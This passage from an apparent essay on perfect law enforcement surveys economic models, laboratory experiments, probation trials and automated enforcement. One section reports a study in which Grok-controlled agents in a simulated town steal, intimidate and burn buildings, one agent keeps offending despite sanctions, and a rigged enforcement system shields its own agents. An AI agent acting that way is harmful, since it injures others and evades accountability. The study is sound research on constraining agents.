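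The calculation is different for an enforcer that blocks acts beforehand. Kaplow compares such an enforcer to a regulator deciding whether to license a drug, who has to weigh the possible harm against the possible benefit. If the possible harm is huge and the benefit modest, the regulator should refuse even when the act is probably harmless. Suppose a plague would do $1 trillion of harm and an honest vaccine project is worth $10 million. The enforcer should then block a project if the chance that it is a disguised weapon exceeds about one in 100,000. If the best available evidence could only bring that chance down to one in 50,000, the enforcer should block every such project, even though 49,999 of every 50,000 would be honest. Greater accuracy would give biologists more freedom only if it brought the chance below about one in 100,000 for at least some projects.

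### Uncertain limits and the buffer

In the models so far, people know which acts are permitted and worry only about being mistaken for someone else. But many rules set a limit on a scale, and people don't know exactly where a court will place the limit or how it will measure what they did. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985) analyses this case using the example of a railway whose sparks may set fire to neighbouring fields.

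Let *x* be the level of fire risk the railway chooses, *h*(*x*) the harm its neighbours can expect, and *v*(*x*) the chance that a court will find that level unlawful. The railway pays for all the harm if the court finds the level unlawful, and nothing otherwise. Let *x*\* be the ideal level, where a little more risk would earn the railway exactly as much as it would cost the neighbours.

Suppose the railway considers going slightly above *x*\*. The extra risk earns it *h*′(*x*\*), the extra harm, since the two are equal at that point. The damages it expects to pay rise for two reasons. There is more harm to pay for if the court rules against it, which adds *v*(*x*\*)*h*′(*x*\*), and the court is more likely to rule against it, which adds *v*′(*x*\*)*h*(*x*\*). The railway's net gain is therefore

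[1 − *v*(*x*\*)]*h*′(*x*\*) − *v*′(*x*\*)*h*(*x*\*).

If this is positive, the railway takes too much risk, as in the familiar case of offenders who hope to get away with it. If it is negative, the railway takes too little, because each step back from the limit lowers its chance of having to pay anything.

For example, suppose the ideal level of risk is 100 units, each unit does $1 of harm, and the court's limit varies around 100 with a standard deviation of 10. The chance of an adverse ruling at 100 is one half, and it rises by about 0.04 with each further unit. The railway's net gain from one more unit is then 0.5 − 4 = −3.5 dollars, so it has a strong reason to stay below 100. The court's errors don't cancel out, even though it is as likely to be too lenient as too strict. Calfee and Craswell find that risk aversion makes people even more cautious.

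The usual advice to divide the harm by the probability of punishment makes this worse. With an even chance of punishment, the railway would pay double damages. The first term in the condition then vanishes, the second doubles, and one more unit of risk costs the railway about $8 on balance. The multiplier that removes the distortion is

*h*′(*x*\*) / [*v*(*x*\*)*h*′(*x*\*) + *v*′(*x*\*)*h*(*x*\*)],

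or about 0.22 here, so the railway should pay less than a quarter of the harm. The formula *f* = *h*/*p* works for a choice such as whether to commit murder, where stepping back a little isn't an option. It can fail badly when people choose how close to come to a limit.

The needless caution comes from the jump in the penalty at the limit. If the railway had to pay only for the harm above the lawful level, a slight breach would cost it almost nothing, and Calfee and Craswell show that it would never be too cautious. It would instead take too much risk, which the usual multiplier would correct. Mild penalties for slight breaches can therefore partly replace accurate measurement. But this remedy suits sparks and speeding better than a list of catastrophic acts, where lawmakers will want a severe penalty for any breach.

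A fixed fine is the same amount, *K*, however small the breach. Suppose the limit is 100 units of some activity, and each unit is worth 1 to the person doing it, up to 120 units. The enforcer checks everyone, but its measurements have a normally distributed error with standard deviation *s*. A person who chooses *x* units gains *x* and expects to pay *K* times the chance that the enforcer measures more than 100.

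A cautious person stops at the point where one more unit would add exactly 1 to the expected fine. This leaves a buffer of

*s*√(2 ln[*K*/(*s*√(2π))]).

The person then compares this with ignoring the limit and going to 120.

| Measurement error *s* | Buffer when *K* = 50 | Buffer when *K* = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.8 | None, because everyone goes to 120 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

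With an error of 10 and a fine of 50, people stop at about 88 and lose almost 12 units that the law allows them. If the state halved the fine to reduce this loss, nobody would hold back at all, because with such noisy measurements, giving up a unit would reduce the expected fine by slightly less than the unit is worth. With an error of 1, the state can halve the fine and people still stay within the limit.

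The smallest fine that keeps people from going to 120 is about 37 when the error is 10, about 22.5 when it is 1, and about 20.3 when it is 0.1. A person gains 20 by breaking the rule in full, so an accurate enforcer needs a fine only slightly larger than the gain, much as Bentham recommended when punishment is certain. The buffer shrinks almost entirely because of the greater accuracy, not the lower fine. At an error of 1, halving the fine shortens the buffer only from 2.4 to 2.1.

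The same example shows the danger of improving detection alone. If the enforcer checks only half the population, a fine of 50 has the same effect as a fine of 25 when it checks everyone. With an error of 10, people therefore go to 120. If the enforcer starts checking everyone and changes nothing else, people cut back to 88. This eliminates the 20 units of forbidden activity, but also nearly 12 units of permitted activity.

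Calfee and Craswell point out that lawmakers can also offset excessive caution by setting a more lenient limit. With an error of 10 and a fine of 50, a limit of about 112 would lead people to choose 100. But lawmakers would have to know how large a buffer people were keeping, and tighten the limit again as the enforcer became more accurate.

### Foreseeing the verdict

In the buffer example, people know the limit and the size of the measurement error. Accuracy helps them less if they can't foresee the verdict.

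Kaplow and Shavell (1996), in *Accuracy in the Assessment of Damages*, make the general point about courts that measure harm. Accuracy can lead people to take precautions that fit the harm they are likely to do, and it gives them a reason to learn about the risks first. But to the extent that they don't know, when they act, how much harm they might cause, accurate measurement can't influence them. Kaplow's example is a car accident. A court may work out precisely how much a victim's future earnings have fallen, but no driver could have predicted the figure, so the precision can't make anyone drive more carefully. (It can still ensure that victims receive the right compensation.)

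The same holds for deciding what is lawful. Kaplow notes that the very fine distinctions a court may draw after the event are irrelevant to compliance if people could not have appreciated them beforehand. A dry cleaner with used solvent may do better under a crude published rule than under a wise judge who later decides what was reasonable. Stein's *Of Two Wrongs That Make a Right* likewise holds that only what defendants could have known before acting matters for deterrence.

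The *s* that determines how much caution an enforcer causes is therefore the error in people's own forecasts of its verdicts. Suppose the fine is 50 and the enforcer measures with an error of 0.1, but people can predict its rulings only with an error of 10. They would keep a buffer of about 11.8, the same as if the enforcer's own error were 10.

Superior intelligence could make this problem worse. Suppose two laboratory procedures look equally safe to a biologist, but the enforcer has calculated that one could produce a dangerous strain after forty generations. It punishes the use of that procedure and permits the other. Both verdicts may be correct, but the biologist can't tell the procedures apart, so she may drop both. Explaining the punishment afterward would help her only in similar cases. She might have more freedom under a less intelligent enforcer with a cruder rule.

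But people don't have to follow an enforcer's reasoning to predict its verdicts. Drivers can tell when a speed camera will catch them, though few know how it works. A long and consistent record of rulings could make even an incomprehensible enforcer predictable in ordinary cases. In unusual cases, people could ask it for a ruling before they acted, which legal scholars have discussed as personalised legal instructions. If its answers were free, immediate and binding, the biologist could ask about both procedures and use the safe one.

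Kaplow expects people who face a rule often, or have a lot at stake, to learn what it requires, while others stay ignorant because learning isn't worth the trouble. Free answers from the enforcer would mostly remove that difference. People would still have to describe their plans to the enforcer and trust that its answer was binding. They also couldn't ask about things they hadn't thought of yet, which is a real limitation in research.

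### When uncertainty helps

Some economists argue that the law works better with a degree of uncertainty. Their models are relevant to the grey zone because they suggest that uncertain enforcement can stop the people who should be stopped while letting others go ahead.

Lang (2016), in *Legal Uncertainty as a Welfare Enhancing Screen*, uses a rule of European competition law that exempts certain agreements between firms, such as exclusive dealing, from a general ban if the firms' market shares are below 30 per cent. Suppose the penalty is large and everyone knows exactly how the authorities will measure market share. Every firm below 30 per cent then makes the agreement, even if it gains almost nothing and does some harm, while no firm above 30 per cent does, even if it would gain a great deal.

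In practice market share is uncertain, because officials have to decide what counts as the relevant market. A firm with a 25 per cent share now runs some risk of a penalty, and gives up the agreement if it has little to gain. A firm with 35 per cent has some chance of escaping a penalty, and goes ahead if it has a lot to gain. The authorities can't see what each firm would gain, but the firms know, and uncertainty leads them to act on what they know. In Lang's numerical examples, the best amount of uncertainty raises welfare by between 30 and 305 per cent compared with certainty. The inputs are invented, so the percentages aren't estimates for any real market. Lang adds that the gains hold only for moderate uncertainty, and that uncertainty may make officials less accountable.

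In *Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty*, Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci (2024) study the rule that people must take the care of a reasonable person. Courts apply one standard to everyone, although being careful is easier for some people than for others. In the paper's main example the standard is 1 unit of care, which is ideal for someone whose cost per unit is 1. Someone whose cost is 0.25 should take 2 units, and someone whose cost is 3 should take about 0.6, but both take 1 because that is just enough to avoid liability. Only people with costs above 4 ignore the standard and pay for the accidents they cause.

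When people are unsure of the standard, they no longer all choose the same level of care. Those who find care easy take more, and those who find it hard take less and accept some risk. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci call this "smoothing". A little uncertainty makes most people too careful and raises the total cost of accidents and precautions. A moderate amount brings that total close to its ideal level, and a lot leads people to take too little care.

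They also describe a "projection" effect, in which people who don't know what a reasonable person would do judge partly by themselves. People who find it easy to be careful assume that others do too, so they expect a strict standard, while people who find it hard expect a lenient one. Each person's mistaken belief moves their behavior towards what would be ideal for them. An enforcer that told everyone the exact standard would remove this benefit.

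These models partly support the critics of complete enforcement. When a speed limit is enforced imprecisely, a driver taking someone to hospital is more likely to risk speeding than a bored driver. A perfectly accurate enforcer that applied the same limit with a prohibitive penalty would stop both.

But the benefit arises only because the rule is too crude and the authorities know too little to improve it. In Lang's model, an authority that could observe a firm's true market share could charge the firm for the expected harm. Only firms that gained more than the charge would then go ahead, even without any uncertainty. In Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci's model, making people pay for every accident they cause has the same effect. Neither solution requires the authorities to know what anyone gains or how hard they find it to be careful. An accurate enforcer could therefore do better than an inaccurate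 one if it charged for harm, but might do worse if it enforced a crude prohibition.

The case for uncertainty is weakest when the forbidden acts are catastrophic. Hardly anyone has a good reason to build a plague, so there are no valuable violations to let through. In Lang's model, firms do some harm even below the limit, so it can be good when those with little to gain drop out. But an honest vaccine project does no harm, so society gains nothing when a biologist abandons even a small one.

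Uncertainty that is good for society may still be bad for the people who live with it. *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by the law professors Scott Baker and Alex Raskolnikov, summarises a model in which uncertainty about the law or the facts harms risk-neutral firms if worse violations bring larger penalties. Suppose a firm pays $10 for every unit by which it exceeds a limit, and it aims exactly at the limit. If the authorities' finding is equally likely to be 10 units too high or 10 too low, the firm pays $100 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of $50. Doubling the error doubles the average to $100, because the firm gets no refund when the error goes in its favour. Uncertainty also harms firms when officials are more likely to pursue worse violations.

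Other kinds of uncertainty leave risk-neutral firms no worse off. Detection may vary with an agency's budget, and penalties may vary with the judge. If the variation is unrelated to how hard a firm tries to comply, the firm cares only about the average. Baker and Raskolnikov also cite a survey of 2,580 businesses in 35 jurisdictions, in which three quarters said they would pay higher taxes in exchange for more clarity about acceptable tax planning. That is only what they told an accounting firm, but it suggests that many would rather have a clear rule than a chance of breaking an unclear one without being penalized.

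Their last result concerns firms that must ask permission first, and uncertainty helps these firms. A cautious regulator approves only plans that seem to clear the legal standard by a wide margin. If it can measure plans exactly, a firm whose plan is barely lawful has no chance of approval. If its measurements are noisy, it will sometimes overestimate such a plan and approve it, and the firm loses little if it is refused. An enforcer that answered people's questions in advance would be in the regulator's position, and one that guarded against catastrophes would have strong reason to be cautious. As its measurements improved, people with lawful but borderline plans would lose their chance of approval unless it also became less cautious.

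## Controlled experiments on certainty, error and mild penalties

In the economic models, a small penalty makes people obey if it is certain and the enforcer rarely makes mistakes. Experimenters have tested parts of this claim by paying volunteers to play games in which they can profit from breaking a rule. The experimenters vary the chance of a penalty, its size or the rate of mistakes, and count how many players break the rule. Hardly any of these games include a permitted activity that players might give up out of fear, so we can learn much more from them about compliance than about needless caution.

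### Theft with a fallible court

*Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012) reports a game that comes close to testing Bentham's claim that, when punishment is certain, taking back the proceeds of a crime is enough to deter it. In the game, 48 students in Milan each received €10 and could steal another €10 from an anonymous partner. In the first version, every thief paid a €10 fine and no honest player did. Stealing left a player no better off, but 29 per cent stole.

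The experimenters then made the court unreliable, while keeping the fine at €10.

| Errors by the court | Share of players who stole |
|---|---|
| None | 29% |
| Half of thieves escape the fine | 81% |
| Half of honest players pay the fine | 87% |
| A quarter of thieves escape and a quarter of honest players pay | 77% |

Under the standard formula for the two errors, each of the three unreliable courts cuts the effective penalty for stealing from €10 to €5, so all three should encourage theft equally, and their effects were nearly equal. The formula gives €20 as the right fine for these courts, but the game doesn't show whether that fine would have brought theft back down.

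In a second study, 144 other students each made a single choice. When half of thieves escaped the fine, 75 per cent of students stole, and when half of honest players were fined, 92 per cent did. Rizzolli and Stanca found that the payoffs could explain the difference. Under wrongful fines, an honest player had an even chance of getting €10 or nothing, while a thief was sure of €10. Under wrongful acquittals, an honest player was sure of €10, while a thief had an even chance of getting €10 or €20. Stealing was worth an extra €5 on average in both cases, but €5 matters more to someone who might otherwise have nothing. This explanation is simpler than supposing that wrongful fines offended people or undermined the idea that the rule was worth following.

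To check this, they changed the players' starting money. With €20 to start, players who could be wrongly fined could no longer end up with nothing, and 78 per cent stole, about the same as when thieves could be wrongly acquitted. With no starting money, 94 per cent stole even though the court never fined an honest player.

Better judgment clearly increased compliance in this game. It couldn't have reduced needless caution, because honest players had no way to be cautious. The court might fine them, but they couldn't lower that risk by staying at home or choosing a different line of work.

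### Fines that only just deter

A larger experiment in Copenhagen shows that a mild fine leaves little room for error. Markussen, Putterman and Tyran (2014), in *Judicial Error and Cooperation*, put 390 economics students into groups of five and gave each student 20 points. Each point a student put into a common pool gave every group member 0.3 points. The group gained 1.5 points in total, but the contributor got back only 0.3, so they did better by keeping the point.

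The experimenters then fined players for each point they kept. A fine of 0.8 left the player with 0.2, less than the 0.3 from contributing, and contributions rose from 24 to 86 per cent of what players had. A fine of 0.6 left the player with 0.4, so keeping the point was still better than contributing it. Contributions roughly doubled anyway, but the gain did not make up for the cost of the fines.

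In the next phase, the computer made mistakes in either 25 or 50 per cent of cases. For some decisions it fined players as if they had kept everything, and for others it did not fine them at all, whatever they had done. Contributions fell, and fell further at the higher error rate. The two kinds of mistake reduced contributions equally.

Errors mattered so much because the fine was only slightly larger than it needed to be. Contributing is worthwhile only if the expected fine on each point kept is at least 0.7. With errors in a quarter of cases, the expected value of the 0.8 fine is only 0.6. That fine would still work with errors in at most one case in eight. If the experimenters had used a fine of 0.71, errors in more than about one case in seventy would have defeated it. The closer a penalty is to the smallest one that works, the more accurate the enforcer has to be. A highly accurate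 enforcer could therefore use penalties that would fail if ordinary police enforced them.

Markussen and colleagues also let groups bid to replace one kind of error with the other. Players would pay to let guilty people escape rather than have innocent people fined, but on the whole they paid no more than the change saved them in expected fines. Yet they recognised that punishing the innocent was worse. When some participants guessed how others in their session would judge each error, 58 per cent answered "unfair" or "very unfair" for a wrongful fine, against 45 per cent for a wrongful escape.

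### When players punish one another

In both of those games a computer decided whom to fine. When people make the decision themselves, poor evidence can make them harsher. Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni, in *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt*, had 192 participants in Bonn play ten rounds in groups of four. In each round players received 20 units and chose how many to put into a pool, which paid each member 0.4 units for every unit contributed. They then saw a figure for each other member's contribution. Depending on the version of the game, this figure was correct always, 90 per cent of the time or half the time, and was otherwise random. In most versions, players could then pay to punish each other, and each unit spent took three from the target.

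Players punished on 13 per cent of occasions when the figures were always correct and on 25 per cent when half of them were random. The experimenters had expected doubt to make players hold back. Individual punishments became slightly smaller, but not by enough to offset the increase in frequency.

| Figures players saw | Could they punish? | Average contribution, out of 20 | Average earnings per round |
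|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct | Yes | 16.8 | 36.7 |
| Correct 90% of the time | Yes | 16.4 | about 35.5 |
| Correct 50% of the time | Yes | 11.3 | 31.2 |
| Correct 50% of the time | No | 8.8 | about 35.3 |

(The approximate earnings follow from the rules of the game and the reported averages.) At 90 per cent accuracy, people contributed almost as much as at 100, but the extra punishment cancelled most of the benefit, a loss that measuring compliance alone would have missed. At 50 per cent, the group would have earned more if nobody had been able to punish.

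Punishment also made some people behave worse. Players who had contributed at least the average gave about 0.5 units less in the next round for each unit of punishment they had received, while those who had contributed less than average gave about 0.7 units more. The drop among the higher contributors is the closest the game comes to measuring good conduct lost through mistakes. But they cut back only after being punished, whereas the biologist who abandons a vaccine project does so in advance.

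Ambrus and Greiner (2011), in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, asked whether harsher punishment could make up for poor evidence. Their 339 students in Sydney played 50 rounds in groups of three, each contributing either all 20 points or none in every round. In the noisy version, the public record listed a tenth of contributions as refusals but never listed a refusal as a contribution. Under the milder rule, each point spent on punishment took three points from the target, up to what the target had just earned from the game. Under the harsher rule, it took six, with no such limit.

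| Punishment available | Contribution and earnings, accurate record | Contribution and earnings, noisy record |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 and 22.8 | 4.0 and 22.0 |
| Milder | 12.4 and 23.7 | 9.6 and 19.1 |
| Harsher | 17.6 and 25.5 | 16.0 and 23.5 |

When the record of contributions was noisy, mild punishment worked worst. It wasn't strong enough to make nearly everyone contribute, so players kept punishing, and those who were punished despite contributing were less likely to contribute in the next round. Harsh punishment produced much more cooperation, but the cost of using it cancelled most of the gain, so players earned about as much as they did with no punishment.

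Accuracy partly made up for mildness. Groups with an accurate record and mild punishment earned 23.7 points a round, about the same as the 23.5 earned by groups with a noisy record and harsh punishment. But even with an accurate record, average earnings were highest under the harsher rule, though the difference from the milder rule may have been due to chance. Players under the harsher rule soon learned to contribute and almost never had to punish anyone. This fits the economists' point that the size of the penalty makes little difference when everybody obeys. An accurate enforcer can use mild penalties, but people may gain nothing from the mildness unless some of them break the rule.

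Much of the damage in these games came from letting every player punish. *Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2019) tested a rule under which a player was punished only if a majority of the group voted for it. Voting increased cooperation and earnings whether records were accurate or noisy. A single punisher may also be more restrained than a group. Markussen and colleagues describe an experiment by Dickson, Gordon and Huber in which one participant monitored the rest. Monitors punished less often when a contributor could be mistaken for a free rider, but contributions then declined faster because free riders had less to fear.

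When people decide whether to accept a central authority, they seem to care whom it punishes. In *Information-sensitive Leviathans*, Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni (2016) let players move between groups with different institutions. The popularity of central punishment depended jointly on how well players could see what others contributed and whether cooperative players escaped punishment.

### Certainty against severity at the same average cost

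In the experiments so far, greater accuracy raised the average fine for breaking a rule, so the drop in rule-breaking is unsurprising. To isolate the effect of certainty, an experimenter has to raise the chance of a fine and cut its size enough to keep that average the same.

In *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, Friesen (2009) had 139 students in Queensland make 30 decisions each. They could pay a known cost to comply with a regulation, or ignore it and risk an inspection and a fine. Where complying cost more than the expected fine, raising the chance of inspection while lowering the fine to keep the expected fine the same reduced compliance in six out of ten comparisons. It made no significant difference in two, and compliance was higher in the other two. At typical values, each percentage point added to the chance of inspection in this way reduced the chance that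 a student complied by slightly less than one point. Friesen concludes that severity deters more than certainty, and recommends that regulators concentrate on heavier fines.

The students who complied in these rounds were paying more to obey than they would have lost, on average, by disobeying, so this result is less damaging to Beccaria than it looks. If a state sets the expected fine equal to the harm, people like them give up something worth more than the harm it would do. The risk-averse hiker who leaves the food alone for fear of a rare, ruinous fine does the same. Certainty reduced compliance because it made students less likely to pay too much to avoid a fine, and by this measure it reduced overdeterrence. The support is indirect, because Friesen didn't design the experiment to test this and the regulation in it had no victims.

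Where complying cost less than the average fine, the mix of certainty and severity mostly made no difference. In one round, every student knew that an inspection would take place, complying cost $5 and the fine was $6. Of the 139 students, 134 complied, so in this simple setting a penalty only a dollar above the cost of complying was enough for nearly all of them.

Students' dislike of risk explains much of their stronger response to severity. Friesen first had them choose between safer and riskier lotteries, and 83 per cent were risk averse. Those who chose more safe lotteries also complied more often. An earlier experiment by Block and Gerety, which Friesen summarises, compared students with prisoners. The students responded more to larger fines and the prisoners to a higher chance of detection, as they would if they liked taking risks. If that holds generally, a state that relies on rare,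 heavy penalties will mostly frighten law-abiding people and have less effect on the people it most needs to deter.

However, risk preferences may not fully explain how people respond to penalties. In another laboratory test, people who disliked risk responded more to severity, but people who liked risk did not respond more to certainty unless the penalty was severe and frequent enough to make the offence a loss on average.

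In Baumann and Friehe's *Proof beyond a reasonable doubt*, students in the role of potential thieves responded strongly to the chance of punishment they expected, but not to the size of the sanction. Those who decided whether to punish them paid attention to the quality of the evidence, but didn't demand better evidence when the sanction was larger. Kaplow argues that a state with poor evidence should combine heavier fines with a stricter standard of proof. But people who can impose heavier fines may not become stricter about proof unless a rule requires it.

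Sousa (2010) found that sanctions failed to promote cooperation when enforcement was unlikely. Together, the experiments suggest that a small penalty can work if it is certain, but they don't establish that certainty deters more than severity for everyone.

### Short, certain jail terms on probation

The best-known attempt to apply that claim to real offenders began in Honolulu in 2004. Judge Steven Alm was dissatisfied with ordinary probation. Officers often overlooked missed appointments and failed drug tests until a judge sent the offender to prison for years. His programme, Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement, or HOPE, replaced this with prompt and predictable punishment. A judge warned probationers at the start that every violation would have consequences. Officers tested them for drugs at random, and anyone who broke the conditions soon went to jail, usually for a few days.

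Angela Hawken and Mark Kleiman evaluated HOPE in 2009 with a randomised trial of 493 probationers. After a year, police had arrested 21 per cent of the HOPE group for new crimes, compared with 47 per cent of those on ordinary probation. The HOPE group failed 13 per cent of their drug tests, compared with 46 per cent for the others. Judges revoked probation for 7 per cent of the HOPE group and 15 per cent of the others, and the HOPE group received about half as much prison time. Making punishment more certain appears to have reduced the total amount of it.

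A larger trial did not reproduce this. Pamela Lattimore and colleagues randomly assigned about 1,500 probationers in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas to a version of HOPE or to ordinary probation. They reported in 2016 that new arrests did not differ significantly between the groups.

The first of several competing explanations is that the programmes replaced different probation practices. Ordinary probation in Honolulu had been very lax. If officers elsewhere were already responding to more violations, HOPE would have added less certainty there, and deterrence theory would predict a smaller effect.

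Alm and other supporters put more weight on how the programme treats people. They argue that HOPE depends on a judge whom probationers see as fair and wanting them to succeed, and on treatment for those who can't stop using drugs on their own. On this account, the other sites copied the jail terms without fully copying the judge's relationship with probationers. But evaluators thought the four sites had followed the model fairly closely. And if success requires an unusually gifted judge, it is hard to attribute that success to the certainty of the sanctions.

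Critics of HOPE, including the criminologist Francis Cullen, doubt that short jail terms do much about the addictions and habits behind repeated offending. They regard the Honolulu result as an exception that officials were too quick to generalise.

The trials can't settle the dispute, because each site changed several things at once. If the effect came from the contrast with lax supervision, a superintelligent enforcer that detected every violation could reproduce it wherever enforcement is now patchy. If it came from the judge, the machine might make sanctions perfectly certain and still have a much smaller effect.

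HOPE also made detection certain for only some violations. Its drug tests could reveal drug use but not burglary, so the fall in arrests in Honolulu must have been an indirect effect, perhaps because people who used fewer drugs committed fewer crimes. Neither trial measured whether probationers gave up lawful activities, such as visiting certain friends or taking a job with irregular hours, for fear of missing a test.

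### One speed limit, 52 programs

In most of these experiments, everyone agreed on what counted as a violation. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay and colleagues tested what happens when somebody has to turn a written rule into an automatic one. They recorded a car's speed during a real commute of about an hour and gave 52 programmers the data and the speed limits along the route. Each programmer, working alone, wrote software to count the violations and issue tickets.

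The programmers had the same readings and limits, but their programs produced very different results. Some issued no tickets, while at the other extreme, a program issued a ticket for every reading above the limit.

The difference comes from details that a speed limit doesn't specify. Suppose a sensor measures a driver's speed perfectly once per second, and the driver stays two miles an hour over the limit for five minutes. A program that treats each reading as an offence issues 300 tickets. A program that treats the whole stretch as a single offence issues one ticket, and a program that allows a margin of five miles an hour issues none.

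Shay and colleagues gave some of the programmers a more detailed specification that lawyers had reviewed, which reduced the disagreement but didn't eliminate it. Real systems also contain choices of this kind. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015), an article by the same research group, notes that red-light cameras often allow a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds before counting a car as having run the light.

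Better sensors would not have helped the 52 programmers. A superintelligence might do better by working out what the legislature would have wanted, but legislators who never thought about one-second violations may have had no preference. Somebody would still have to choose, and that choice could determine whether a driver is free to drift slightly over the limit or owes 300 fines. If the authorities published the program, or let people test their plans against it, drivers would at least know which to expect.

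### Prevention and punishment in a simulated town

In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) used AI agents instead of human participants. They built a simulated town in which ten agents could work, talk, vote and make laws, and could also punch, intimidate, steal and burn down buildings. A Grok language model controlled every agent, and each agent had its own written personality. The researchers chose Grok because it had produced the most violent society in an earlier simulation by another group.

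They first compared preventing crimes with only recording them. In one version, the software refused any command to commit one of the four crimes, so, almost by definition, the agents committed none in eight runs. In another, the software kept a tamper-proof, signed record of every action, but nobody used it. Crime stayed at about the same level as in the town without records.

The researchers then tried punishment. At first, agents could report a crime only by going to the police station, and they reported so few that the test was nearly worthless. In a later study, agents could report from anywhere. The researchers compared five runs with ordinary witness reports to five in which the software checked reports against the signed record.

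| | Witness reports | Signed records |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes committed | 154 | 118 |
| Crimes reported | 50 | 39 |
| Reports proven | 21 (42%) | 36 (92%) |
| Proven reports as a share of all crimes | 14% | 31% |

The researchers built most of the rise from 42 to 92 per cent into the town's rules. For witness reports, the software decided at random whether to accept the evidence, using the rates at which police in New South Wales take legal action over similar crimes. With signed records, it accepted every report that matched a real crime. The researchers could therefore learn only how the agents would respond.

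The agents reported only about a third of crimes in either version, so even nearly perfect proof led to a sanction for fewer than one crime in three. Hyland-Wood and colleagues estimate that an agent gained 80 points of influence from an act of intimidation and lost 210 if a report of it was proven. With a third of crimes reported and every report proven, the expected penalty was about 69 points, which was still less than the gain. Agents would have had to report more than about 38 per cent of crimes for the expected penalty to exceed it. In the terms used earlier, the signed record greatly improved judgment, but noticing stayed poor.

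Crime was lower with signed records in four of the five pairs of runs. But the researchers had told the agents in that version that a reported crime was always proven, so the announcement, rather than the proof, may have reduced crime. The reduction was clearest among agents who rarely offended, whose crimes fell from 28 to 11. Most crimes in both versions came from one agent, Anchor, whose written personality called for "productive conflict" and physical confrontation. Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour.

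Penalties had no visible effect on Anchor, but blocking its actions did. In that respect it resembles the people in Bostrom's argument who would destroy a city whatever the consequences. But Anchor is a language model instructed to seek conflict, so we shouldn't infer much about human offenders from it. The results are more relevant to an enforcer that has to restrain AI agents as well as people, though they come from one model and a handful of runs.

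Prevention seemed to have no drawbacks partly because of how the researchers designed the experiment. The software removed four of the agents' 39 commands, and every use of those four counted as a crime, so it never had to distinguish crimes from permitted acts that resembled them. Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure what honest agents lose under prevention. They did see some displacement. In one run where the software allowed a limited number of each type of crime, the agents used up their quota of intimidation and started punching.

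The last study showed how much the results depend on an honest enforcer. The researchers divided the agents among three organisations and let one of them run the enforcement system. When that organisation cheated, the system let through 71 crimes by its own agents and upheld none of 42 complaints about them. It also upheld all 55 false accusations that the organisation made against innocent agents. When every organisation checked the records for itself, the same cheating led to no crimes and no wrongful sanctions. The researchers had an interest in this result because they had invented the record-keeping system they were testing, though they registered their plans in advance and published their code and data. They didn't let the agents attack the system itself.

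### What short games leave out

A wrongful fine in the Milan game cost a student €10 at most, and the session took less than an hour. People who might lose a career or their liberty could be far more cautious, or try much harder to evade detection. The experimenters also told the students the exact chance of every kind of error. People living under a new enforcer would have to guess, and a nervous person might stay well within the legal limits for years even if the enforcer never made mistakes.

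The length of a game can reverse its result. Ambrus and Greiner describe an earlier 50-round game with accurate records, in which punishment cost players more than it gained them for roughly the first ten rounds and paid off afterwards. With noisy records, the milder punishment in Sydney was still not paying off after 50 rounds. Nobody knows what would happen after 50 years, when most people would have grown up with the enforcer and might no longer think of its rules as something they could break.

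Habits formed when enforcement is certain may also be fragile. Markussen and colleagues describe an experiment by Dai, Hogarth and Villeval in which the experimenters stopped auditing players and didn't tell them. Players who had faced frequent, regular audits noticed and stopped cooperating sooner than those who had faced occasional, irregular ones. A society used to a nearly perfect enforcer might behave badly if the enforcer ever failed, but a game in which enforcement never stops can't test for this.

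None of the players could change the rules, so the games offer no evidence on whether lawmakers would legalise what they used to tolerate. Experimenters could study needless caution more easily, by giving each player a profitable, harmless task that the monitor sometimes mistakes for theft, varying how often it makes that mistake, and counting how many players give the task up. They could then make the monitor more accurate without announcing it, and measure how long players take to return to the task.

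## Cases in which a rule came to be enforced almost completely

Unlike laboratory volunteers, truck drivers, video makers and baseball players have lived for months or years with machines that enforce rules people used to enforce inconsistently. Their experience, and that of motorists who pass speed cameras, bears on whether people complied, what happened to the violations that everyone had tolerated, whether penalties fell, as Becker's model predicts when detection becomes cheap, and whether anyone rewrote the rule.

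### Truck drivers' hours

Federal rules have limited the working hours of American interstate truckers since 1937. Levinson writes in *‘Data Driven’ Review* that truckers, their employers and their customers have evaded the rules ever since, whenever the rules interfered with making money. In the 2010s a trucker could drive for 11 hours in a shift, had to stop driving 14 hours after coming on duty, and then had to take 10 hours off. Drivers recorded their hours on paper. If a warehouse kept a driver waiting for three hours, the driver could write down a later start and finish the trip.

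In 2012 Congress required long-distance truckers to use an electronic logging device, which connects to the engine and is much harder to falsify than a paper log. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration set the technical standards in *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents* (2015), which also included measures against using the devices to harass drivers. The Department of Transportation expected the change to prevent 1,844 crashes and save 26 lives a year. The mandate took effect on 18 December 2017, and strict enforcement began on 1 April 2018.

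Scott, Balthrop and Miller studied the results in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring* (2021), using four million roadside inspections and every federally recordable crash between January 2017 and September 2018. Many of the largest carriers had installed the devices years earlier, so the mandate changed little for them. According to the University of Arkansas, where Balthrop worked, the researchers used eight of these carriers as a control group for the small carriers that installed the devices only when the law required it. Anything that affected the whole industry, such as a busy year for freight, should show up in both groups.

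*Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, an article in the trade magazine MHL News, reports that the most serious hours violations fell by roughly 36 per cent soon after the mandate and by more than 50 per cent under strict enforcement. Before the mandate, inspectors found an intentional violation, such as a false log or driving past the daily limit, in 10.6 per cent of inspections of independent owner-operators, who drive their own trucks. That share fell to 8.0 per cent in the first months after the mandate and then to 6.0 per cent.

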